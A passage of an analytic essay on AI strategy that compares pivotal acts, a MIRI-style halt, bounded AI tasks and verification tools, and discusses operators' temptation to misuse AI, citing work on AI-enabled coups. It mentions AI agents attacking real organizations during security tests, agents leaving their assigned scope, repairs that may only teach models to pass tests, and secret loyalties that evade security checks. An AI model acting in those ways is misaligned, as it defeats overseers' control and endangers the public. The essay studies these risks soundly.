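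As a fallback, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field if they later decide to. It also mentions Nate Soares's suggestion that researchers work on whole-brain emulation or on making people smarter instead of on AGI. This reverses the order of the 2017 plan, because people would stop AGI first and then develop the technology themselves. One reader replied that brain emulation is probably decades away and extremely dangerous AI only a few years away, so the halt would have to last a long time.

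The choice between a halt and an aligned AGI depends partly on what the AGI could do. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment* notes that AI companies don't seem to be planning a pivotal act. It concludes that aligning one AGI wouldn't reduce existential risk, because somebody else could still build an unaligned one. It therefore calls for global rules on hardware or data. A commenter replied that people would need a ban only if they couldn't build an AI trustworthy enough to improve itself and expand industry enormously. Such an AI would be closer to a sovereign than to a task-limited system, so the original argument still holds for people who can build only the limited kind.

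The same commenter thought the biggest obstacle to a ban was doubt about the size of the risk. Research that demonstrates the risk might therefore be the most effective way to change policy.

### Many modest tasks

Demonstrating a particular risk is a task that an AI could help with and finish. It is part of a broader approach that replaces the pivotal act with useful, non-pivotal work by many AI systems. One reason to expect this approach to fit the technology comes from a reader of *AGI Ruin*, who thought AI services would be numerous and specialized, each only slightly more powerful than what came before. There would then be many alignment problems instead of one, and solving them would resemble the ordinary engineering of cars and skyscrapers.

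Automated alignment research is the most ambitious of these tasks. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. If someone has identified a failure and can measure it, reducing it to a set level is a bounded task. The operator can state the result she wants, limit the budget, and test the repaired model on new cases. She still has to make sure the repair didn't just teach the model to pass the test.

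More open-ended research is harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went much the same way. There were only two cases, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. But the contrast with the ten repaired failures is plausible, since a researcher with an open question also has to decide what would count as a good answer.

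People would also have to judge the results. Suppose 10,000 AI systems each produce one research result a week, and an expert needs a working day to check each one. The project would need 2,000 experts to keep up. If it relied on other AI systems to do the checking, it would have to align those as well. Unlike work on a transit map or a protein, alignment research is about how to oversee and correct AI, so an AI that does it well will learn a great deal about its overseers' methods.

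Security work divides into finishable pieces more easily. An AI can look for flaws in one program, fix them and stop. Better security could keep a reckless group from stealing a leading model, which would preserve a careful project's lead. However, finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The agents that attacked real organizations in the summer of 2026 were taking cybersecurity tests. Good security also doesn't stop a well-funded group from training its own dangerous model.

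AI could also help design tools for verifying an international agreement, such as a device that shows inspectors whether a data center is training a large model, without revealing anything else about the work. Much of this is ordinary engineering, so an AI could design the device without a detailed understanding of people, and human engineers from rival countries could test it before anyone relied on it. These tools would address one of Yudkowsky's questions about the immune system, which is how anyone could monitor so many computers. Governments would still have to agree to sign and to admit inspectors.

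A modest task can therefore contribute to MIRI's halt or serve as an alternative to it. Current systems might do much of the verification work before a halt began, so nobody would have to build a more dangerous system to do it.

### A series of tasks without an end

The modest approach also has a problem, which is that the project as a whole may never finish. Each task ends, but the operators can always assign another, such as fixing the next failure.

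Arbital's test for a task applies to an agent's preferences, so the result depends on whether the agent is taken to be the AI alone or the AI together with its operators. An AI that finishes a repair and waits has a bounded goal, even if its operators would like to continue forever. The combined system fails the test, since it would always prefer to put in a little more effort. That failure is acceptable as long as people actually choose the tasks, because they can reconsider after each one and the AI has no preference about what comes next.

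A series of bounded tasks can gradually become an open-ended job for the AI, even if each task stays as bounded as before. The operators may ask the AI to suggest the next task because it knows the work best, then start approving its suggestions by habit, as users of coding agents often do with permission requests. To avoid idle time, they may then let it start the next task without asking.

Limits that reset with each task also lose their meaning over a long series. If every task may change the world by a small amount ε compared with the moment the task began, 1,000 tasks may change it by up to 1,000ε. Tools, passwords and notes from earlier jobs may accumulate in the same way. The operators therefore need limits for the whole project. If they will accept a total risk δ of disaster over n tasks, each task can carry a risk of only about

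δ / n.

A total risk of 1 percent over 10,000 tasks means a risk of one in a million per task. Nobody can measure a risk that small by running tests, since even 10,000 tasks without a disaster wouldn't show that it was so low.

A definite end point would help. For example, the operators could stop when inspectors can reliably detect large training runs, and then decide publicly whether to begin another project. "Until alignment is solved" is a poor end point because people don't agree on what would count as a solution.

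### Comparing the candidates

The table compares the main candidates on the three conditions.

| Task | Is it bounded? | Can people align an AI capable enough to do it? | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a fixed list of theorems | Yes | Probably, since a simple program can check the proofs | No |
| Burn all GPUs | Only if nobody makes more | Not with present methods | For a while |
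| Upload fifty researchers | Yes, for the AI's part | Unknown, because it requires technology far beyond what people have | Only if the researchers solve alignment before another project builds a dangerous AGI |
| Run an AI immune system | No | Unknown | Critch assumes so for the sake of argument |
| Reduce a measured alignment failure | Yes | Partly, as long as the tests are sound | No, but many repairs might help a lot |
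| Do open-ended alignment research | Not without a separate end point | Doubtful, since people can't easily judge the results | Only if developers adopt the results in time |
| Find and fix security flaws | Yes, one program at a time | Partly, though current agents sometimes leave their assigned scope | No, but it protects a careful project's lead |
| Design tools to verify an agreement | Yes | Probably | Only if governments make and enforce an agreement |

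No candidate clearly meets all three conditions. Acts that might be enough without anyone's cooperation require an AI that people don't know how to align. Tasks that people could probably manage with nearer-term systems are enough only if companies and governments act on the results.

A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described this as a trade-off between technical and political ability. Someone with unlimited technical ability could build an aligned superintelligence without anyone's help or consent, and someone with unlimited political ability wouldn't need an AI. Realistic plans need some of each, and the less they have of one, the more they need of the other. On this view, modest tasks can meet the strategic need, but not alone. MIRI's 2017 plan relied little on politics and heavily on alignment research, while its present plan does the reverse.

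### The operators' temptation

All of these plans also depend on how the operators behave, and limiting the task does not reduce the moral hazard that Arbital warns about. An AI could carry out the order "Take control of these twelve buildings tonight and obey only me afterward" with limited effort and few side effects outside the buildings. A genie that is perfectly aligned, in the sense that it does exactly what its operator means, would do so.

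Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to help them, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of these might refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

- A leader could replace human staff and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
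- Someone inside an AI project could build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass their security tests and later take part in a coup.
- A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking, and use it to build up their power until they can take over.

Davidson and colleagues think a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

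A project that plans a pivotal act comes close to the third case by design. Yudkowsky wants the act to happen while only one or a few groups have AGI. MIRI's conditions for an adequate project included strong security and closed research. Both make sense for preventing theft and accidents, but they keep outsiders from seeing what the leaders ask the AI to do. Davidson and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, with AI projects sharing their most advanced systems with several parties, governments overseeing the projects more closely, and critical institutions buying AI from more than one supplier.

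MIRI also required "trustworthy command" and a commitment to the common good. It explained in a comment on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that everyone in command should understand how dangerous the work is, and that non-technical managers shouldn't be able to stop the technical leaders from deleting the system or abandoning the project. The leaders should also care about people alive now and about the distant future, and be humble enough not to rush ahead with every idea that sounds good to them. The deletion rule protects well against accidents but does little against a technical leader who wants power, and a project can't easily verify that its leaders are humble.

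Hiring makes this worse. Critch argues that a project that plans to invade other companies' property has to recruit people who will break serious rules for what they consider the greater good. He notes that the head of such a company would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

Defenders of pivotal acts answer that the situation differs from an ordinary struggle for power because everyone dies if nobody acts, and the universe has more than enough resources for everyone if somebody does. One defender compared a pivotal act to a fire department putting out a fire before asking for everyone's opinion. But a fire department works under laws, and other people can take its equipment away afterward. The operators of the only AGI might not face either constraint, and they could keep claiming that the emergency wasn't over.

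Even a small temptation becomes dangerous when it is repeated. If an operator has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving in with each order, she has about a 26 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300 orders. Joint control would reduce this risk. Suppose each of three operators has a 5 percent chance of agreeing to an abusive order. If any one of them can give it alone, the risk is about 14 percent, but if two must agree, it is about 0.7 percent. These figures hold only if the operators decide independently, which is unlikely if the leader chose the other two.

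The AI could also refuse some orders. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against misuse and to check their systems for secret loyalties. An AI that refuses some tasks can still be corrigible, because it can still accept every shutdown and correction. But operators who can correct the system can also train it to stop refusing, so someone else has to control, or at least inspect, changes to the system.

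The minimality principle also provides some protection here. An AI that can design a brain scanner but knows little about strategy or persuasion is less useful for a coup, although its engineering might still produce weapons. A single pivotal act also gives the operators fewer chances to misuse the system than years of modest tasks would, provided they switch it off afterward. The advantage of modest tasks is that many groups can do them with systems of similar strength, so no group has the only powerful AI, though each still faces temptation.
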